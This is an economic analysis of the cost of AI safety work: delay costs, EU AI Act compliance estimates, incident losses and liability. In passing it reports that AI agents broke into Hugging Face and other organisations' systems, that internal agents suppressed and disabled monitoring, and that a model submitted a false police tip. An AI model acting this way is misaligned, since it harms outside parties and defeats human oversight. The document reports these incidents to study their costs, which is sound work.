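We can use Anthropic's accounts to estimate what a two-week delay would cost a developer of its size. Anthropic's research compute cost at most $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $36 million a day. We assume that a 14-day pause affects a quarter of that compute, roughly the share of its reinforcement learning chips that OpenAI had on Astra-class models. The affected hardware costs about $126 million over the two weeks. We also assume that 85% of it moves to other work and that the developer throws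 nothing away.

The example uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, or $185 million a day, and assumes that 85% remains after serving costs. The release slips by the same 14 days. The other assumptions vary between the cases.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of redirected work, relative to the original | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Extra revenue from the new model | 2% | 10% | 20% |
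| Hardware loss | $19 million | $72 million | $126 million |
| Postponed profit | $44 million | $221 million | $441 million |
| **Total** | **$63 million** | **$293 million** | **$567 million** |
| Total as a share of quarterly revenue | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

*Calculated from the formulas above. The percentages in the first two rows are assumptions.*

Adding the two losses is not double counting, because the calculation values the hardware at its cost rather than at what the research done on it might eventually earn. Adding a dollar value for the lost lead would be double counting, since a smaller lead is harmful mainly because it reduces future sales.

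The estimated cost of a delay depends most on the extra revenue from the new model, which is also the least certain input. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters. If all of that growth had come two weeks later, the company would have taken in about $930 million less in the third quarter. That is a reasonable upper limit on the revenue lost to a two-week delay, since existing products, new customers and additional chips also contributed to the growth.

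In the middle case, each day of delay costs about $21 million, more than the $16.4 million estimated earlier for the whole assessment of a major release. A developer deciding whether to add a test should therefore worry less about its price than about whether it will delay the release. Spending several million dollars to finish a week sooner would cost far less than the week of delay.

A two-week pause could set research back by anywhere from about 1 day to 14. In the middle case, the pause removes about 14% of useful research compute for those two weeks, which delays research by about one day if ε is 0.5. If the paused run is essential to the next model, that model arrives two weeks late.

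Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are among the rivals that could benefit from a delay. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. A two-week delay would use up about 15% of that lead if the open-weight developers kept to their schedule. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lead in cybersecurity as of October, so a two-week delay would use up only about 7% of it.

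The lead over another closed developer can be much shorter. Anthropic's releases in the second half of 2026 came about 51 days apart, so a two-week delay takes up more than a quarter of the time between releases. That could change which company has the best model on sale during those weeks, even if it barely changes the gap with open-weight models.

A six-month delay would be far more serious. If open-weight developers kept their present pace, a closed model that was three months ahead when finished would reach customers about three months after an open-weight model had matched it. This lag would be shorter if open-weight developers depend on copying released closed models, because the delay would slow them too.

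## What compliance with the EU AI Act costs

Developers choose most of their safety work, but the law now requires some of it. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Published estimates of the cost of complying range from 0.07% to 17% of the investment in a model. The low estimate is for general-purpose models, while the high one is for a different part of the Act that mostly does not apply to frontier developers.

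### Two sets of rules

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the component inside it that produces its output.

The duties for AI systems depend on how they are used. The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, check data quality, provide for human oversight and register the systems. Chatbot providers mainly have to ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine. The European Commission estimated when drafting the law that 85% of AI systems would face no obligations.

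The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, must also test them and reduce the dangers. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others because of their capabilities or number of users.

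A frontier developer's models fall under the second set of rules. The high-risk rules apply to the developer only if it sells a product for a high-risk use. If another company builds a recruitment tool on Claude and sells it under its own name, that company is normally the one that has to comply with them.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and added new prohibitions (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The deadlines for general-purpose models did not move (HaystackID, *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*), so frontier developers gained little from the delay. They did gain a single supervisor, the Commission's AI Office, for systems they build on their own general-purpose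 models (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

### What a frontier developer has to do

The main duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* summarises.

| Duty | Models covered | Overlap with what frontier developers already do |
|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | All general-purpose models | Partial; system cards contain some of it |
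| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All general-purpose models | Probably small |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All general-purpose models | Small |
| Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of knowing the model will reach it | Systemic risk only | None |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk only | Large |
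| Track and report serious incidents | Systemic risk only | Partial |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | Systemic risk only | Large |

*The last column is a judgment, not part of the law.*

Only the cost of meeting the systemic-risk duties is mainly a safety assurance cost. Copyright paperwork is a cost of selling in Europe, but it doesn't make a model less dangerous. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk.

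The Act states these duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from nearly 1,000 stakeholders, fills in the details. The Commission approved it on August 1, 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show compliance in another way. Signatories get a detailed method for complying, and the AI Office may count their commitments in their favor when it sets a fine, but they are not legally presumed to comply.

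The Code therefore makes compliance cheaper mainly by reducing guesswork. A developer that refuses to sign still has the same underlying duties, and has to design and defend its own method of meeting them. Meta refused to sign in 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

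The maximum fine is calculated from turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. A fine imposed in 2026 could reach about $138 million for Anthropic and $392 million for OpenAI, based on their 2025 revenue. In 2027, Anthropic's maximum will be over $1 billion, because its revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was already about $33 billion.

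The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, who has represented model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were more complicated than their title suggested. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions on Article 55. According to the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, more than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

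OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter urging the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The letter suggests that the Commission had not yet taken those steps.

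The AI Office has few staff for enforcement. Its evaluation unit had 36 when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure, 40, for everyone at the office working on AI safety. The middle estimate given earlier for one major release assumed 50 staff at the developer alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the nonprofit Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small office can send many questionnaires, which take developers' time to answer, but it can examine only a few models closely. An implementing regulation that took effect on August 10 sets out how the office may conduct these examinations, including the technical access a developer must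 provide and the appointment of outside experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

### Where the 17% came from

The best-known figure for the cost of the Act predates all of these duties. It comes from a supporting study by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, which the Commission published on April 21, 2021, the day it proposed the law. The study put compliance at 17% of the total cost of investing in AI, as DataGuidance's *EU* reported.

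The calculation started with a typical AI system costing €170,000 and priced five requirements for it:

- training data, €2,763
- documents and record-keeping, €4,390
- information for users, €3,627
- human oversight, €7,764
- robustness and accuracy, €10,733

These add up to €29,277, or 17.2% of €170,000. The study estimated totals for the market by assuming that companies break even, so that spending on AI equals its market value, and scaling the compliance cost in proportion. It counted certification costs separately.

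The 17% figure applies only to high-risk systems and is based on a company that would otherwise do none of the required work. A firm that already keeps records and checks its software for accuracy would pay less.

The figure of up to €400,000 comes from a report by the Center for Data Innovation, part of what Tech Monitor calls a pro-industry US think tank. The report's press release gives it as the possible cost to a small or medium-sized company that deploys a high-risk system (Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). Most of it is evidently the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control and check its own work. The 2021 study put the cost of a new one at up to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance, or up to €401,400 in the first year. A company that already had one, as many makers of medical devices do, would only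 need to extend it.

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) used the study's figures to estimate that the Act would cost the whole economy €31 billion over five years, with the yearly cost exceeding €10 billion by 2025. It also concluded that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

That yearly total is hard to reconcile with the limited scope of the law. If compliance costs 17% of investment, €10 billion of compliance implies about €59 billion of regulated investment a year. The Commission expected at most 15% of AI systems to face any obligations. If those systems also received 15% of investment, total European investment in AI would have to be about €390 billion a year. The report seems to have applied the 17% to a great deal of investment in AI that the Act does not regulate, which would also explain why its predicted fall in investment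 is so close to 17%.

After headlines announced that the law could cost the economy $36 billion, CEPS (2021) clarified in September that the figures behind them were based on its own study. The academics Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticised both the Commission's analysis and the report by the Center for Data Innovation, which they describe as a high-profile US lobbyist.

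The disputed €31 billion figure is still in use. In March 2026, it appeared again as the cost to Europe's innovators, in the headline of an article by the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026, in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*). Her article concerned companies that make machines and medical devices, the kind of company the high-risk rules do affect.

### Why a percentage fails for large projects

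In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues tested the 2021 method on an imaginary software company with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenue of €23.2 million. They then recalculated the cost in two other ways.

| Method | Cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of AI market value, as in the 2021 study | €3,977,779 | 17.3% | 70.6 |
| Same percentage, applied to R&D spending | €610,947 | 2.7% | 10.8 |
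| Price of the software and activities needed | €301,200 | 1.3% | 2.75 |

The first method implies that the company would need almost half its workforce to comply, more people than it employs as developers, which is enough to rule out the method for a company of this size. The third method lists what the company would have to buy and do, and gives a cost less than a tenth as large. It is still a model rather than a measurement, and Pellegrino and colleagues say it needs empirical testing.

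The mismatch is much worse for a frontier developer, because the time needed to document a model does not rise in proportion to the cost of building it. Anthropic's R&D expense ran at about $19.5 billion a year in the first half of 2026, and 17.2% of that is $3.4 billion. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 11,000 people working full time on compliance.

The figure also leaves out the cost of testing for weapons risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting a model from theft, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Anyone who wants a percentage for a frontier model has to work it out from the cost of these duties. Some safety costs, such as running filters, do grow with the size of the business.

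### The Future Society's estimate for general-purpose models

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published the first detailed estimate of these costs in December 2023, when EU negotiators were deciding whether to regulate general-purpose models at all. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a version of the rules that the European Parliament had drafted in June. The nonprofit chose this version because it was the strictest under consideration.

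Internal evaluation is one of three parts of the estimate, which assumes that a team of five works full time for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations. Three are operations and legal officers paid €200,000 a year, and two are professional red teamers paid €424,906 a year, the highest salary found in an Anthropic job advertisement. The team costs about €362,500 for the three months. The evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute. This work is in addition to the red teaming that developers already did.

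For external evaluation, the paper assumes ten days of an expert's time at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000 and a month's work by one and a half of the developer's staff, for a total of about €92,000. It also assumes that one in ten models trained with 10^24 operations will fail and have to repeat the evaluation. At 10^26 operations, it assumes that nine in ten will, and that the evaluation will last three months instead of one.

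The third part is a flat €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. The paper's prices for these come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The same €330,000 quality system therefore makes up most of the critics' €400,000 and a large part of an estimate that its authors call negligible.

| Training compute (operations) | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
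| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

*Compliance costs in euros calculated from the paper's three parts.*

Compliance cost as a share of investment falls by a factor of 19 from the top of the table to the bottom, mostly because investment grows 33-fold while the compliance cost grows by only 70%.

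The share looks small because the investment figure includes the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. For GPT-4, chips and other hardware make up €413 million of the €457 million, and staff account for most of the rest. The Future Society argues that the purchase price is the right comparison because the real obstacle is the money a developer has to raise. By contrast, the Commission estimates in its guidance that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Measured against €50 million, the compliance cost would be about 2% instead of 0.42%.

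The other assumption that most affects the result is that five people handle internal evaluation. If GPT-4 had needed fifty, the share would have risen from 0.22% to about 1.2%. The paper omits the cost of several parts of Article 28b, including data governance, cybersecurity and a public summary of copyrighted training data.

The Future Society wanted strict rules, and its paper recommends stricter requirements than those under negotiation. The organization therefore had a reason to find a low cost, just as the Center for Data Innovation had a reason to find a high one. The paper's assumptions are at least specific enough for readers to change them.

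### The same sum with the final duties and 2026 spending

The simplest way to update The Future Society's estimate is to keep its highest cost, €1.41 million, and change only the spending it is compared with. That cost is about $1.5 million at the exchange rate the paper used. It would be 0.06% of the roughly $2.7 billion Anthropic spends on R&D between major releases, or 0.6% of a final training run costing $270 million.

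However, the final law requires more work than five people can do in five months. A developer now has to maintain documentation for several models at once, answer the AI Office's questions, report incidents and keep its copyright policy up to date. The estimate below prices a year of that work for a company of Anthropic's size. It includes the share of testing that the developer does only because of the Act, based on the earlier middle estimate of $118 million a year for assessing releases.

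| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff | $1.5 million (5 people) | $15 million (25 people) | $100 million (100 people) |
| Outside lawyers at $500 an hour | $0.5 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Testing done only because of the Act | None | $11.8 million (10%) | $118 million (100%) |
| **Total per year** | **$2 million** | **$32 million** | **$238 million** |
| Share of R&D expense | 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.2% |
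| Share of revenue | 0.006% | 0.10% | 0.7% |

*Staff work 2,000 hours a year at $150, $300 or $500 an hour. Lawyers work 1,000, 10,000 or 40,000 hours. The staff numbers, hours and testing shares are assumptions. Shares use twice Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026.*

The high case is almost certainly too high because it assumes the developer would test nothing without the Act, and developers were already testing their models before the duties applied. The low case could be right for a company that already met the Code's standards and only had to write up the results, though it allows little time for an investigation like the one OpenAI and Anthropic now face.

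On these totals, a developer would save money by leaving the European market only if Europe provided less than 0.12% of its revenue in the middle case, or 0.9% in the high case. This assumes that 85% of revenue is left after serving costs. A threat to withdraw over these compliance costs alone would not be very believable. But the table leaves out several costs that may be larger, and those could give a developer better reasons to withdraw.

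### What the Act requires during testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, which is what prompted the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of the law's scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and the Commission interprets this in its guidance to mean that some duties apply before release.

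Suppose a developer had Anthropic's research compute, at most $13 billion a year, and used 30% of it for monitored inference. With OpenAI's 20% overhead, the monitoring would cost up to $780 million a year, about 25 times the middle estimate for compliance. Article 55 might require some monitoring of this kind if it covers internal testing.

Even then, most of the $780 million would not be a cost of the Act at a company like OpenAI, because it introduced its monitoring after its own agents caused damage. That spending would become a cost of the Act only if the company later wanted to monitor less and the Act prevented it. A rival that had never monitored its training would face the full expense at once. The Act can therefore cost a careless developer far more than a careful one, which narrows the gap between what they spend on monitoring.

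Uncertainty itself raises costs, because a developer that doesn't know which of the two readings will prevail may pay lawyers to prepare for both, or monitor more than either requires. Industry groups have complained about this from the start. CCIA's *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) presents a legal analysis by Martin Ebers, who warns of legal uncertainty and unjustified compliance costs but thinks the Act already contains the tools to fix the problem.

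### Copyright and late launches

The copyright policy the Act requires is cheap to draft, since a lawyer can do it in weeks, but it may be expensive to follow. The developer may have to drop part of its training data, which could make the model worse, or pay to license it. A public summary of training content can also help rights holders decide whom to sue. The estimates by The Future Society and the Center for Data Innovation both leave out these costs, which would be difficult to calculate without knowing what is in the data.

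A developer may also delay its European launch to finish its paperwork. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before launch, so any delay depends on how well the developer has prepared. In the earlier middle case, each day of delay postponed about $16 million of profit worldwide. If Europe provides a fifth of revenue, which is a guess, each day of delay there would postpone about $3 million.

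Delaying a single model by ten days would then cost as much as the middle estimate for a full year of compliance. Ten-day delays to seven releases in a year would cost about $220 million. For a developer deciding how many compliance staff to hire, the cost of delays longer than ten days matters more than the cost of salaries.

Some AI products launched late in Europe before the Act's duties applied, so not every delay can be attributed to AI safety law. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but launched it in the EU only in July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Apple held back AI features from European customers in 2024 and cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. To measure the AI Act's effect, a researcher would have to compare European launch delays before and after August 2025 and separate out the products that privacy or competition law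 had delayed. Companies also have some incentive to blame regulation for delays that had other causes.

### How unreliable the American forecasts are

Two US states have laws aimed at the same companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York, far below the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover.

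A developer that complies with the EU Code has done much of the work that both states require. Most of the additional cost comes from adapting documents and meeting different deadlines for reporting incidents. Adding together separate full estimates for each jurisdiction would count the same evaluations three times.

Official estimates for American rules give some idea of how wrong forecasts of compliance costs can be. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, Rinehart (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply with two new privacy rules in California and a proposed federal reporting rule for developers of advanced AI. He then compared their answers with the official estimates.

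| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting by AI developers | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the official figures are probably too low. The chatbots' estimates are weak evidence for that, because the chatbots had never done the compliance work and their estimates differed from one another as much as from the official figures. ChatGPT's first-year range for automated decisions was mostly below the official one. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic", and the comparison mainly shows how uncertain they were.

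The federal figure has a simpler weakness, which is that it depends on the assumed number of companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that proposed the rule, estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for "between zero and 15 companies", and Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. With only five companies, each would need 1,000 hours, close to Claude's answer. One chief executive, who ran a cryptocurrency payments company rather than an AI developer, thought the rule would cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. That is 11 to 16 times the cost of 333 hours at $150 an hour, which is about $50,000.

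Small changes in assumptions also produced very different totals for California. The official study priced a risk assessment at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 for each business, and its scenarios varied the share of businesses affected from a quarter to all. The present value of the cost over ten years ranged from $4 billion to $32 billion. Rinehart got the higher figure by assuming that every business had to comply and hired consultants at $148 an hour. For the rule on automated decisions, the range was $18 billion to $210 billion.

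A review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, provides better evidence of error. In 2018 the office examined 200 of federal agencies' estimates of paperwork burden. Rinehart reports that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The agencies had often relied on an analyst's personal judgment and rarely checked the estimates once the rules were in force.

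The EU estimate could easily be wrong by as much. If the middle figure of $32 million a year were ten times too low, compliance would cost about $320 million a year, or 1.6% of Anthropic's R&D expense. That is slightly more than the earlier middle estimate of $293 million for delaying one major release by two weeks, which included both postponed profit and the hardware's loss of usefulness.

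## What safety work earns or saves

Safety work can win customers and prevent expensive accidents. Both returns lower its net cost:

net cost = assurance cost − profit from extra sales − expected losses avoided.

The expected losses avoided equal the drop in the chance of an incident multiplied by what the incident would cost the developer. A safety position can drive customers away, and the lost sales then add to the net cost of safety work. Alignment training sometimes makes a model more capable, which lowers the net cost.

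### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions safety on its first page and describes the company's legal structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety and responsibility. If a reputation for safety attracts customers, even a small increase in sales would pay for a lot of safety work. Anthropic's safety research used at most $390 million of compute in the first half of 2026. At a margin of 85% after serving costs, about $460 million of extra sales, or 2.8% of the company's revenue, would have covered that compute.

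Anthropic's commercial success doesn't show that customers pay for safety, because its models are also very capable. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that business customers kept paying premium prices despite a backlash over cost and restrictions, but also that the company's models topped most independent benchmarks. PitchBook's research for investors (2026) puts Anthropic's share of the enterprise coding market at 54% and attributes that share to its coding tool, Claude Code, rather than to its safety work.

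PitchBook treats Anthropic's unusual governance mostly as a source of uncertainty. Before the prospectus came out, it scored the company's governance 8.0 and expected the final score to be between 5.5 and 8.5, so it saw more room for the score to fall than to rise.

"Safety" can also mean several things to a business customer. A bank wants a coding agent that doesn't delete its files, and it wants its records kept safe from thieves. It benefits directly from both, so it has an obvious reason to pay for them. If a developer stops a stranger from building a biological weapon, the bank benefits only as much as everyone else, including the customers of every other developer, so it has little reason to pay extra, even if its managers care about the danger.

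Anthropic's data retention rule for Fable 5 put two kinds of safety, data security and misuse prevention, in conflict. The businesses that declined the model because of the rule evidently cared more about data security than about having a better model or helping prevent misuse by other people.

A developer could learn more from its own sales records if it asked customers who chose between two models of similar price and ability for their reasons, and recorded reliability, data protection and the prevention of serious misuse separately. Otherwise, even if most buyers surveyed called safety important, the developer would learn little about whether testing models for weapons risks earns anything back.

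### What the Hugging Face break-in cost OpenAI

Safety work also saves developers the cost of the incidents it prevents. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of that cost, although OpenAI has not published a total.

OpenAI first had to respond, and a company spokesperson listed detailed technical reports, independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The labour was probably a minor expense, since a hundred engineers working on it for ten weeks at $150 an hour would cost $6 million.

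Hugging Face asked for much more than that: $100 million of compute and the full records of the agents' actions, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by July 27.

OpenAI also paused training and released Astra late, and that delay probably cost even more. The middle estimate of what a two-week delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size was $293 million. If OpenAI lost a similar amount and also met Hugging Face's request for compute, the total would be almost $400 million.

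Legal exposure is the hardest part to price. In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to ask the company's chief executive for answers (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*), and EU regulators made their own inquiries.

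California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance under state law. Boone's report gives no dollar amount for the claim. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. A court would first have to decide what those profits are, because OpenAI as a whole made a large loss in 2025. If an order to change how the company trains or tests models slowed research, it could cost more than a payment.

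Legal claims against AI developers can be large. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a $450 million payment in Anthropic's settlement of *Bartz*, a copyright case brought by book authors. The case did not involve safety, so it is weak evidence of how a court would value the harm from a break-in.

More safety work would not necessarily have eliminated OpenAI's legal exposure. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A developer with better security could answer that charge more easily. But Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A developer that looks for problems and publishes them gives opponents evidence to use in court, which makes honest testing more expensive.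 Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so publishing less would also carry legal risk.

OpenAI lost trust, but it may not have lost many sales. Demand for Astra was so high in September that the company had to turn away some new subscribers. OpenAI's spokesperson said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. If customers believe that, they have less reason to leave, because they don't expect a rival to be safer. An incident that damages the whole industry's reputation puts the responsible company at less of a disadvantage to its competitors than one that damages only its own.

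### When a safety position loses business

Anthropic lost US government business because it limited how its models could be used. It refused to permit every lawful government use, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense) designated the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

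| Loss | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled government contract | $200 million | Minevich |
| 2026 revenue at risk from defence work alone | Hundreds of millions of dollars | The Standard |
| Possible fall in 2026 revenue across the business | "Multiple billions of dollars" | The Standard |

The first figure, about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026, comes from Minevich's (2026) commentary *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*. The other two come from Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, in court filings quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the lost profit after serving costs would be $1.7 billion, more than twice what a year of compute for Anthropic's safety research would cost at the rate of the first half of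 2026.

Rao made his estimate while Anthropic was asking a court to block the designation, so he had a reason to stress the harm. He also warned that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It already had about $131 billion in cash in October, according to Mowshowitz. Revenue also grew enormously during the year, but nobody can observe how much faster it would have grown without the dispute.

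By June, the Department of War said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. Private customers may have reacted too. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contract protections.

A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

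Anthropic told investors about another costly government action. In June, the Department of Commerce restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. This loss is harder to attribute to Anthropic's safety positions, because a government might restrict a very capable model regardless of its developer's views on safety.

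Even the Pentagon losses came from a decision about what customers may do, not from safety assurance in the ordinary sense. Anthropic could have kept all its filters, tests and monitoring and still sold its models to the military for any lawful use. A competitor that wanted to avoid a similar dispute could therefore drop its limits on military use and keep all its safety tests.

Developers also face political risk if they have too few safeguards. In the same year that the federal government penalised Anthropic for its restrictions, California sued OpenAI for having too few safeguards. A developer can't eliminate political risk just by doing more or less safety work.

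### Harm that falls on outsiders

Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation that led to the break-in, but it had to deal with the consequences. Any money it spent on repairs appears in its own accounts, not OpenAI's, unless OpenAI compensates it. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on someone outside the decision that caused it.

Smaller incidents can also cost people other than the developer money. Philadelphia police officials said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). If detectives spend a week checking a false tip, the city pays their salaries for that week.

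Preventing such harm is therefore worth more to society than to the developer. The private return on safety work includes the developer's extra sales and the losses it avoids. The social return includes the harm everyone else avoids, but not sales the developer takes from an equally safe competitor. A developer that considers only its private return will stop spending on safety while further work would still do more good than it costs.

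A company can choose to consider more than its own finances. Anthropic is legally required to weigh stockholders' interests against other aims and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, according to its prospectus. It also gives general authority to elect a majority of its board to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. These arrangements let the directors spend money to protect outsiders, but they don't repay the company for doing so. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will push hard for safety because he thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

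### How liability and insurance change the net cost

Liability makes the developer pay for some of the harm it causes to others. Leaving sales aside, the developer's yearly net cost is

C − Δp × (D + λH).

C is the cost of the safety programme, and Δp is how much it lowers the yearly chance of an incident. D is the developer's own loss from an incident, H is the harm to outsiders, and λ is the share of that harm the developer has to pay for.

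Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year and lowers the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. An incident would cost the developer $400 million in delay and other direct losses, and would cause $5 billion of harm to outsiders. The $400 million is close to the rough figure for the Hugging Face break-in, and the other numbers are invented.

| What the developer pays for | Yearly saving from the programme | Yearly net cost |
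|---|---|---|
| Its own losses only | $20 million | $80 million |
| Also 10% of outside harm | $45 million | $55 million |
| Also 50% of outside harm | $145 million | −$45 million |
| Also all outside harm | $270 million | −$170 million |

*A negative net cost means that the programme saves more than it costs.*

The programme pays for itself if the developer expects to pay for at least 32% of the harm to outsiders. How much it would pay depends on whether victims sue, whether they can prove what caused their losses, and what a court awards. An order to give up profits, like the one California wants, would depend on what OpenAI gained, so the amount could be much larger or smaller than the harm.

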